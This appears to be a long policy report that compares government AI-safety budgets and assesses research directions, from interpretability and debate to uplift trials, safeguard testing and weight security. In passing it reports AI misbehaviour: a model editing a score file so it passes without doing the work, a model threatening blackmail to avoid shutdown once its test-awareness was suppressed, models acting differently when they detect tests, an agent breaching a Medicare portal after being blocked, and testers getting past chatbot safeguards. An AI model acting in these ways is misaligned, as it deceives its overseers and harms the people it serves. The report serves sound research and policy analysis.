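Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, of which about C$27 million goes to research run by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. The institute shares the initials CAISI with its American counterpart, so their budgets are easy to confuse. Australia committed A$29.9 million to its own AI safety institute, which later helped respond to the Medicare breach. That money is mainly for setting up a public body to test and advise, rather than for grants.

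The European Union's clearest figure is the roughly €9 million contract for which the European Commission sought outside help in 2025, to assess general-purpose models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The contractors would help the Commission enforce the EU's AI Act, so the money pays for tests and expertise more than new science. Horizon Europe, the EU's general research programme, also funds work on trustworthy AI, but its funding calls mix safeguards with privacy, fairness and ordinary product quality.

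Singapore put S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and made the centre its AI safety institute two years later. The money also covers privacy technology and other research on digital trust, so only part of it funds AI safeguards research.

Japan placed its AI safety institute, founded in February 2024, inside an existing government agency for information technology, so its costs are hard to separate from the agency's other spending. China's spending is even harder to count. The association that represents China in international discussions of AI safety, formed in 2025, links existing universities and laboratories. These are funded by general science grants, local governments and companies, and a project on reliable language models may not be labeled as safety work.

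### The figures side by side

The amounts below cover different periods and different kinds of work, and some of them overlap.

| Government | Programme | Amount | Period | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million or more per project; $1.5 million cap in the first cycle | Up to one year per project | University research; the cap leaves out computing |
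| United States | NIST's AI work | At least $55 million | Fiscal 2026 | Research and measurement well beyond safeguards |
| United States | CAISSI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Expansion of research, standards and testing; may be part of the $55 million |
| United Kingdom | AISI | About £66 million | Each year | Staff, testing, research and some grants |
| United Kingdom and partners | Alignment Project | £27 million | Fund as of February 2026 | Research grants, partly with company, donor and foreign money |
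| United Kingdom | Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Several years from 2024 | Research on mathematical guarantees |
| Canada | AI safety institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | The institute and C$27 million of research |
| Australia | AI safety institute | A$29.9 million | Initial commitment | Setting up and running the institute |
| European Union | Technical help for the AI Act | About €9 million | Contract sought in 2025 | Risk assessment and testing for the regulator |
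| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million | From 2022 | Digital trust research, including privacy |

The three countries with the most usable figures together spend roughly $125 million to $150 million a year, around a quarter of what Anthropic alone may have spent on safety in the first half of 2026. AI Forge's implied range and CAISSI's ceiling account for between $14 million and $40 million of this. AISI and a quarter of the Safeguarded AI budget add about £81 million, or $105 million at $1.30 to the pound, and Canada adds about $7 million. The estimate could be much too high because it includes all of AISI's running costs, or much too low because it leaves out most of NIST's AI research.

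Governments spend far more on making and using AI than on safeguards research. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion to boost AI in the scientific research it supports (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times CAISSI's ceiling for 2026, though the two may cover different lengths of time. The White House's senior science adviser expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027, so the increase for AI comes as other science loses funding.

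The Pentagon has also asked for $4.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for its own AI infrastructure, according to the military news site Defence Blog. All of it depends on a special budget bill outside the ordinary defence appropriation, so the Pentagon may never receive it. Neither amount is purely for capability research, because much of the $5 billion could pay scientists to use existing AI tools, and a military data centre can run safety tests as well as train models.

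Canada's spending is easier to compare because one budget covered both computing and safety. Its 2024 AI package totalled C$2.4 billion, including C$2 billion for computing and C$50 million, or about 2%, for the safety institute. In 2025, China created a 60 billion yuan investment fund for its AI industry, and the EU planned a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. Governments hope to recover at least part of these investments, whereas research grants bring no financial return, so comparing the two amounts exaggerates the difference in what taxpayers finally pay.

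Total spending is uncertain partly because US agencies do not report safeguards research as a separate item. An NSF grant for "reliable machine learning", for example, could be counted or left out. Defence and intelligence agencies have funded relevant work for years. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a programme in 2019 to detect hidden backdoors in AI models, but public totals would omit any classified projects. Free computing from companies is also hard to value, since cloud credits with a list price of $5 million might cost the company far less to provide.

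## Which research would help people understand and steer AI models?

Much of the public money goes to research on one problem, which is that nobody can tell what a model learned in training by reading its code. Interpretability researchers examine the trained model to find out, alignment researchers try to change the training, and researchers in scalable oversight help people judge work they could not check on their own. A smaller group tries to prove mathematically that a system will stay within set limits.

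AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two aims for Britain's Alignment Project: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. Proofs mostly serve the first aim, alignment training serves the second, and interpretability and oversight can help with either.

### Interpretability

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers that adjust them. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that tends to appear with a particular concept, such as "spider" or "French". Finding such a pattern establishes only a correlation, since the pattern might help produce the model's answer or might be a by-product of computation elsewhere in the network. To find out, researchers change the feature, leave everything else alone and see whether the answer changes.

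In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked the company's model, Claude, how many legs the animal that spins webs has. To answer, Claude has to identify the spider, although the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers found a pattern for "spider" in the model's middle layers. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This shows that Claude used the pattern to reach its answer and that the pattern was not just a by-product.

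The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains how the researchers found the patterns. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change at a given layer would affect the model's chance of producing that word, then or later. They averaged the results over a thousand texts to separate a general readiness to produce the word from its use in a particular sentence. To exchange two patterns, they measured how strongly each was present and swapped the strengths. For example, if "spider" had a strength of 6 and "ant" had 1, "spider" would end up with 1 and "ant" with 6.

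They repeated this on 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to the one that fit the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which are larger models. These rates are impressive because random damage to the network would rarely produce that particular answer.

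Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model's layers than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it computes the answer. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the "spider" pattern contained a trace of "8" and swapping it changed the answer directly.

The same team also showed that a correlation can mislead. They gave the model eight passages and several tasks that depended on the passage's language. With a Spanish passage, the "Spanish" pattern appeared about equally often in every task. When the researchers replaced that pattern with "French", the model named the wrong language and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. An inspector who saw "Spanish"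 in the readout could not have known from that alone whether the pattern mattered to the task.

Changing a feature can also mislead researchers. Pushing it far beyond its values on ordinary text may activate parts of the network that the model does not normally use for the behaviour. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) therefore separates four claims that researchers often conflate.

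| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Association | The feature still tracks the concept on new examples |
| Control | Setting the feature to a known value changes the behaviour as predicted |
| Sufficiency | Copying the feature's natural value into a different input reproduces the behaviour |
| Use | Removing the natural value weakens the behaviour, or restoring it after earlier damage brings the behaviour back |

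Sufficiency is the share of a natural difference in behaviour that a feature can reproduce. Suppose a model declines to answer 80% of questions about obscure films and 20% of questions about famous ones, a difference of 60 percentage points. A researcher copies the feature's value from the obscure questions into the famous ones, and the model now declines 26% of those. The feature has reproduced 6 of the 60 points, so its sufficiency is 0.1, and most of the difference must depend on something else.

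Che and Li applied this test to a feature that other researchers had linked to unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Pushing the feature very hard made the model decline nearly every question about unfamiliar names, but setting it to values that occur naturally reproduced only a small fraction of the difference. In another small model, a set of 147 features for matching verbs to their subjects scored high on both sufficiency and use, so the test does not reject everything.

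Reading a model's internal state accurately may not help anyone correct the model. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used 400 medical cases that physicians had reviewed, of which 144 were hazardous. A simple detector trained on the internal numbers of a model called Qwen rated a hazardous case above a harmless one about 98% of the time, although the model's own answers missed many of the hazards. The researchers then tried to correct the answers by changing features inside the model. One common technique identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing them corrected no errors. The best method they tried corrected only a minority of the errors. A hospital could still use the detector to alert a doctor to hazardous cases, but this would not correct the model's answers.

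Some explanations of AI models may not describe anything real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead salmon. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

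Researchers disagree about how much of a large model they will ever understand. Many came to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because one neuron responded to both cats and cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that they misread the evidence. Cammarata studied newer versions of an old image model, with the same size and training data but a better design. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the original's last layer, compared with 99% to 100% in the improved version. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and extends its conclusion to most neurons in models with trillions of parameters.

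According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata and Hilton could both be largely right, because someone can label most of a machine's parts without knowing how they work together. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) found Goodfire's work well thought through but noted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques apply to those companies' private designs.

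Companies have some reason to pay for this research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it. But a company that sells an interpretability tool has less reason to pay someone to show that the tool doesn't work. Public money could pay independent researchers to repeat important results, including the causal tests and the comparison with random networks. Anthropic has released code that applies its method to openly available models, so a university could begin without access to Claude.

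Funders could also build a better collection of test cases. Researchers often test a tool by training a model to hide some odd behaviour and then checking whether the tool helps an investigator find it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether success on these implanted behaviours carries over to faults that arise naturally. Collecting natural faults and establishing their causes would be slow, and the results would be useful to every company, including competitors of whoever paid for the work.

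### Alignment training

After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further by having people or other models score its answers, then adjusting its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This works well for many ordinary purposes, but it can fail in two ways that need different remedies.

Goal misspecification means that the score a model is asked to improve does not capture what people want. In a pre-release audit, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and the model edited the file containing the score without improving the system. If developers rewarded a model for that score during training, they would teach it to do the same again. They could fix this by measuring performance in a way the model cannot alter.

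Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the scoring rule is right but the model learns a different goal that earned the same score during training. In a standard example, a program is trained to reach a coin in a video game. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, the program may learn to run right. If the developers then move the coin, the program runs past it, though it still jumps over obstacles just as well. A better scoring rule would not have helped, because the existing one already rewarded reaching the coin. The developers needed more varied levels, or some way of discovering what the program had learned.

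Nobody can vary every relevant condition in training, so DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their own competence and ask people for guidance when the stakes are high. A calculation shows why this could help with both kinds of failure. Suppose an action is worth 10 if the user wants it and costs 1,000 if the user does not, and asking first costs 1 in lost time. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the action, the two choices are worth:

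- acting at once: 10*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*)
- asking, then acting only with approval: 10*p* − 1

Asking is better unless *p* is above 99.9%. If the penalty for a mistake were only 20, the threshold would fall to 95%. A model that followed this rule would interrupt people mainly when a mistake would be serious, so it could still be useful. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had been blocked repeatedly first, and any of those blocks would have been a good time to ask.

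The calculation is reliable only if *p* is accurate, so that about 99% of the actions the model rates 99% likely to be wanted are in fact wanted. A model that has misgeneralised may be very confident and wrong, especially in a situation unlike its training. The calculation also assumes that the model gives weight to what the user wants. If training has taught it some other goal, it gains nothing by asking. Better estimates of uncertainty are therefore a partial remedy, and DARPA asks applicants for tests that give other people evidence that the model will follow an operator's intent.

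The Anthropic research that included the spider experiment also produced a promising training result. The researchers had found that the model's internal reasoning uses representations of words it might later produce. They predicted that changing what the model would say if interrupted would also change how it reasons. So they trained a model to state ethical principles when stopped mid-task and asked to reflect, without directly training it to behave more ethically in the task itself.

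The model's behaviour improved measurably even when nobody interrupted it. Patterns for words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its internal readout during those tasks, and when the researchers removed the patterns, most of the improvement disappeared. The removal makes this evidence more convincing than an ordinary before-and-after comparison, because it connects the better behaviour to a change inside the model. However, the result comes from one company studying its own models, and it does not show how well the training would hold up under strong pressure to get a task done.

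The main obstacle is that good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Anthropic put Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario in which it worked as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and found compromising information about him. The model never threatened blackmail. But patterns in the model for "fake" and "fictional" appeared while it was still reading the emails, and when the researchers suppressed them, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Suppressing patterns is an artificial intervention that could have disturbed other things too, as Che and Li's work suggests. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a perfect score as proof that the training succeeded.

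Misgeneralisation is most likely to appear in rare situations, which companies have less reason to study than the ones their customers meet every day. Public money could pay for open training environments in which researchers know the right goal and can change the conditions one at a time, as with the coin. Small models are enough for some of this work, and AI Forge promises universities access to frontier-scale computing and models for experiments that need more. Outside teams could also check whether the reflection training works on models from several companies, since each company has little reason to test it on its rivals' models.

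### Scalable oversight

Training a model on scores depends on the scorer being able to recognise a good answer. A person can usually tell whether a summary of a short article is accurate, but may not be able to judge a long computer program or a claim in advanced chemistry. If the scorer gives high scores to answers that only look right, the training will produce more of them. Scalable oversight is meant to keep human judgement useful as the work gets harder.

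In debate, the best-known method, AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope that a judge can confirm an error more easily than find one. If one system defends a 40-page proof and its opponent claims that a step on page 31 divides by zero, the judge only needs to check that step. The method fails if the judge cannot tell a real error from a persuasive false accusation.

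*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this with debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge. The researchers recorded the judges' beliefs beforehand to separate the effect of the debate from prior knowledge. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debates and 57.6% afterwards. If debate made no difference, a gain this large would occur by chance in about 3% of such experiments.

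The gain is encouraging, but judges who are wrong more than 40% of the time should not approve dangerous experiments. Very confident judgements after the debate were more reliable. The claim that the benefit carried over to related topics is weak. Accuracy on those topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the statistical test gave a p-value of 1.0, which provides no evidence of a real difference.

Less capable AI judges did worse than people. Debate brought them no comparable gain in most settings, and its effects on accuracy ranged from significant improvement to decline. This matters because training a frontier model requires a very large number of scores, and developers would like AI judges to provide most of them to limit costs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives more reason to hope that debate can help supply scores for training. However, its judge sees the problem,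 the proposed answer and a critic's argument, so the task may be easier than judging an unfamiliar scientific dispute.

The gap in ability between the judge and the system may keep growing, which is the larger obstacle. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recounts a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared methods of oversight in four games, rating overseers and systems much as chess federations rate players. For a given gap in ability, debate had the highest success rate of the methods tested, but every method became less successful as the system being overseen grew stronger. Debate may therefore let people supervise somewhat more capable systems without solving the problem permanently.

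Another approach is to have an automated judge decide the cases it is confident about and escalate the rest, as in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026). This leaves fewer answers to review, but it misses errors the judge makes with high confidence. If such a judge were confident about 80,000 of 100,000 answers and wrong about 2% of those, 1,600 errors would enter the training unreviewed. *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports confident errors, including on answers whose style was designed to mislead, and advises against making any automated judge the sole arbiter of important decisions.

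The US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped fund that project, and OpenAI provided computing credits. It is a fair example of what a public funder can support. Companies have more reason to develop judges that speed up their own training than to find out and publish how often those judges are confidently wrong.

Larger experiments with human experts would also be a good use of public money. A study would need roughly 620 judgements before the debates and 620 after to detect a true gain of about eight percentage points, the size reported for related topics. This assumes an 80% chance of detecting the gain and independent judgements. At $200 for each expert's time, the judging would cost about $124,000, far less than AI Forge's grants. Governments also employ experts in weapons, intelligence and infrastructure whom companies cannot easily hire for a study, and a persuasive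 wrong answer in these fields could do severe harm.

### Mathematical guarantees

A test can find a failure but cannot establish that there are none. A system that passes a thousand tests could still fail in about 0.3% of uses, or 3,000 times in a million, even when the tests closely resemble real use. A proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. Engineers have proved important properties of ordinary software, such as the core of an operating system, and some researchers want to do something similar for AI.

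Such a guarantee has three parts. A model of the world describes what can happen and how the system's actions affect the world. A specification states precisely what must never happen or must always be true. A proof, checked by a separate program, shows that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

For example, an AI agent might pay a company's bills from an account containing $50,000. The world model is a rule that each payment reduces the balance by its amount. The specification requires at least $10,000 to stay in the account. Before each payment, a checking program requires proof that the balance minus the payment is at least $10,000. A payment of $30,000 goes through and leaves $20,000. If the agent then tries to pay $15,000, the program blocks it. As long as the world model is right, the balance cannot fall below the limit, however clever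 or badly trained the agent is.

But suppose an employee withdraws $12,000 at a cash desk that nobody included in the world model, and the balance falls to $8,000. The guarantee has failed, even though the proof contained no mistake and the agent did nothing wrong. Critics of this approach object that the real world is full of things that a world model leaves out.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the three parts to agents that act through software tools. An agent may choose its own actions, but when it requests an action that could affect a protected system, it must supply a proof that the action respects an agreed contract. A checker examines the proof before the action runs. Nobody has to understand the agent's internal reasoning, which is a big advantage because interpretability is still limited. The method still requires a description of every relevant change that could occur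 while the agent works, including changes made by others. The paper therefore recommends restricting access to the protected system. In the example, the company would close the cash desk or require withdrawals there to pass the same check.

Even with a perfect description of the world, a safety proof would rest on several assumptions. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) sets out conditions under which an accepted proof makes a deployed system safe. The checking program must not accept invalid proofs, the mathematical theory behind it must be free of contradictions, and the model that researchers proved safe must match the system people use. A developer who updates the system therefore cannot rely on a proof about the earlier version.

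*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no single formal system can certify every safe behaviour once behaviours become complex enough. Developers can still use formal verification, because they need to certify only the behaviour they intend to allow and can require a separate proof for each case. As a result, the checker will sometimes reject a safe action.

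The difficulty of describing the world is more serious. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research topic but acknowledges that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct". One possible solution is to have AI systems learn the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that researchers can already learn world models with measurable error, and that an agent could refine its model as it gains experience. Engineers could then use the measured error to decide how much safety margin to leave. But researchers measure error in situations that they or the agent have encountered, and a catastrophe may arise in an unfamiliar one.

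Some specifications are hard to write even when the facts are clear. "Keep at least $10,000 in the account" is easy to turn into mathematics, but "Do not help anyone to make a biological weapon" is not, because the same advice about growing bacteria can help a student or a terrorist, and the system may never learn which of them it is helping. Better tools for finding proofs would not solve this. AI systems can now prove very difficult theorems, which should make proofs much easier to produce, and most of the remaining effort will go into deciding what to prove.

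Guarantees therefore look most useful where engineers already have good descriptions and can control access. The Singapore Consensus notes that guarantees can be applied to only some parts of a system. For example, engineers could prove that an AI agent cannot open a particular valve in a water treatment plant even if they don't know everything the agent might want.

A precise description of a water plant or an electricity network would benefit every supplier that wants to work there, so no single company is likely to pay for it. Governments could fund these descriptions and have engineers from the plants check them against real operating records. They could also fund checking programs that anyone can inspect, since an error in a widely used checker would undermine every guarantee that relied on it. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme is already a substantial investment in this approach. A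 funder could limit the risk by starting with a few narrow systems and paying a separate team to look for events that the descriptions leave out.

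## Which research would help test, secure and verify AI systems?

Companies keep releasing frontier models that nobody can fully explain or prove safe, so governments also need research on more practical problems: measuring how much a model would help someone do harm, making its safeguards harder to bypass, protecting its weights from theft, and checking what other people are using their chips for. Researchers can do most of this work without understanding the model's inner workings.

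### Dangerous-capability evaluations

The cheapest way to evaluate a model is to give it an exam. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. An exam like this measures what the model knows, but a government wants to know how much more a person could do with the model's help, which is called uplift.

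In an uplift trial, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly divide them into two groups. One group gets AI and the internet, the other gets only the internet, and both attempt the same tasks. If 30% of the AI group and 20% of the other group succeed, the ratio of their success rates is 1.5. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated, and researchers could mistake that advantage for uplift.

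*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. On three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores, the novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models to their full ability.

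*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, all without safety filters, and 76 to a group with only the internet. Neither group was taught the techniques, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

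Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but so few finished that the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of those with AI and 18.8% of those without it would finish. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

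The partial results look better for AI. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a gap just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Using a statistical model chosen after the trial to pool all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Most likely, mid-2025 models gave novices modest help. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model.

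It is less clear why the help was so modest. Many biologists believe that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only by practice and a text-based model would struggle to pass on. Bad advice may also have played a part. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined transcripts from the trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was part of the barrier, better models can help novices more even if they still can't pass on tacit knowledge, so a government in 2026 should not take much comfort from a trial of 2025 models. But only another trial could show whether novices would now succeed.

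The speed of AI development is the main practical obstacle to such trials. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Companies update models while a study is under way, people get better at using AI, and comparison groups that don't use it are increasingly hard to find. All of this happened to some extent in the laboratory trial. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models before it ended, and four people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally. Researchers can ask companies to keep a fixed version of a model available, but the result describes a model that may soon be out of date.

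A trial also differs from a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far current biosecurity tests are from estimating real-world risk. A trial can show that one step of an attack has become easier, but intelligence officers may be better placed than biologists to judge the other steps.

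Test results can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Exam questions and simulated networks look different from ordinary work, and a model may have learned in training to behave differently when it encounters them. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 5% of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 1% while users experience 4.5%. Running more tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 4.5%. A model that recognises a test of hacking or biology could also do badly on it and appear less dangerous than it is.

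Models probably recognize uplift trials as tests less often than they recognize exams, because the requests come from real people who are confused about real experiments. For other tests, researchers can look for signs of recognition inside the model, as Anthropic did when it suppressed the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They can also build tests from records of ordinary use, but companies hold those records, so a public funder would have to negotiate access as well as pay for the work.

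Official guidance on methods is at an early stage. On 24 November 2026 CAISSI released a first draft on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence".) A draft from earlier in the year, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Ten members of an international network, including Britain, Japan and the European Union, have also agreed on a list of good practices and open questions, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. Common methods would make results easier to compare. At present one study can report a fourfold gain in accuracy and another no gain in completed tasks, and a reader needs expertise to see that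 the two results do not conflict.

#### Classified tests

The United States is also building a classified process for assessing the hacking ability of AI models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days from 2 June to develop it. They must measure models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

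Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very useful for making a pathogen would fall below the threshold. The order provides no new money for testing. Its only provision on grants directs budget officials to find out whether existing programmes have funds for AI that detects software vulnerabilities.

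Keeping the test secret prevents attackers from learning which abilities the government fears most and developers from training their models on it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test for mistakes. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Liu suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure premises and do not depend on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision. This seems a sensible use of public money, though the extra assessor's work would have to fit into a period of at most 30 days.

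Independence matters for open studies too. The laboratory trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and the donor Sentinel Bio. Both had representatives on the trial's advisory board but no authority over its design. A larger trial would need a larger funder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, given the success rate in the internet group, researchers would need roughly 700 participants. If each attended 37 sessions, as the average participant did, and earned $25 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $2.6 million, close to the largest grant that AI Forge lists.

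Governments can also run tests that no single company has much reason to pay for. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general-purpose coding agents can reconstruct such tools from limited information. If they can, withholding details gives little protection, and the tools' developers need to know this even though others built the agents.

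### Adversarial robustness and misuse safeguards

Companies usually protect a public model in several layers. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters on requests and answers, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. Researchers in adversarial robustness look for ways to get past these layers and try to fix the weaknesses they find.

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, four of the most used AI platforms. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, all four produced feasible information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack. Each platform's safeguards responded to the requests, but the investigators got past them, and each test took less than 12 hours. GAO checked the results with experts. The information was not new,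 but the platforms combined it into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO ran only one test on each platform and that the companies told investigators they had since improved their safeguards. The tests therefore show that determined people could get past the protections in spring 2026, but not how often an attacker would succeed now. They also had no comparison group, and GAO could only estimate how much time AI saves. An uplift trial with a harmless planning task could measure this.

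SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a more encouraging example. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, got early access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October 2026 and tested several versions, including one with the outer filters off. That version rarely refused requests in one biological misuse test, although earlier models had refused them with the filters off. SecureBio reported this within four days, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so the public would probably have been safe as long as the filters worked. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after testing began.

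An inner layer is worth repairing even when the outer one works. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and an attacker can try 300 times, there is about a 95% chance that at least one attempt gets through. Adding a second layer that independently stops 99% of what remains reduces that chance to about 3%. Real layers are less independent, because both may miss the same unusual requests. Testing each layer separately, as SecureBio did, is the only way to find out how much protection each provides.

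Stricter filters also block innocent users. Suppose a platform receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 come from people planning serious harm. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A company that frustrates 10,000 customers a day loses business, while most of the harm from a missed request falls on other people, so the company is likely to choose a looser setting than the public would want. Research in this area can ease the trade-off without regulation, because better methods could reduce both kinds of error.

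Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to protect. Users can leave out the developer's filters and can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. Some researchers are trying to make models that resist retraining, or that never learn the most dangerous material. This work is a good candidate for public funding because companies that keep their weights private gain little from it, and those that give their weights away earn nothing directly from making them safer. A government should still expect many of the methods to fail.

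Public bodies can also help researchers compare their results. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft set of common terms for attacks on AI agents and defences against them. A useful next step would be to repeat tests like GAO's on each major release, with several trained testers per platform and hidden tasks. Congress would then learn whether safeguards were improving, which a single test per platform cannot show.

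### Weight security

The safeguards on a private model protect the public only while the company keeps control of the weights. RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, set out five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop, with a rough idea of the people, time and money involved in the attack.

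| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate effort by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
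| 5 | A leading state agency on one of its top priorities | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from level 4 to level 5 is the hardest. A state that gives an operation top priority can recruit a company's staff, tamper with its equipment before delivery, and use software flaws nobody else has discovered. At this level the company can't rely on good passwords and prompt updates, because the chips, the building and the employees could all be compromised.

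One useful defence limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A thief could copy one terabyte (a trillion bytes) of weights in about 13 minutes over an ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits a second. But 25,000 people reading the model's text at the same time need only about 5 megabytes a second. If the connection could carry no more than that, and the thief hid the stolen data in 1% of the traffic, the copying would take about 230 days, giving defenders much longer to notice. The limit works less well when the model produces video, or when hundreds of researchers need direct access to the weights for their experiments.

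The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has published a plan for a national effort to make level 5 achievable, by some of the people behind the RAND levels. The plan's main point is that the United States should develop the tools now, whether or not it decides to use all of them. If officials waited until a model became vital to national security, they would still be years from being able to protect it. IFP proposes two to three years of coordinated work, led from the White House, in five areas:

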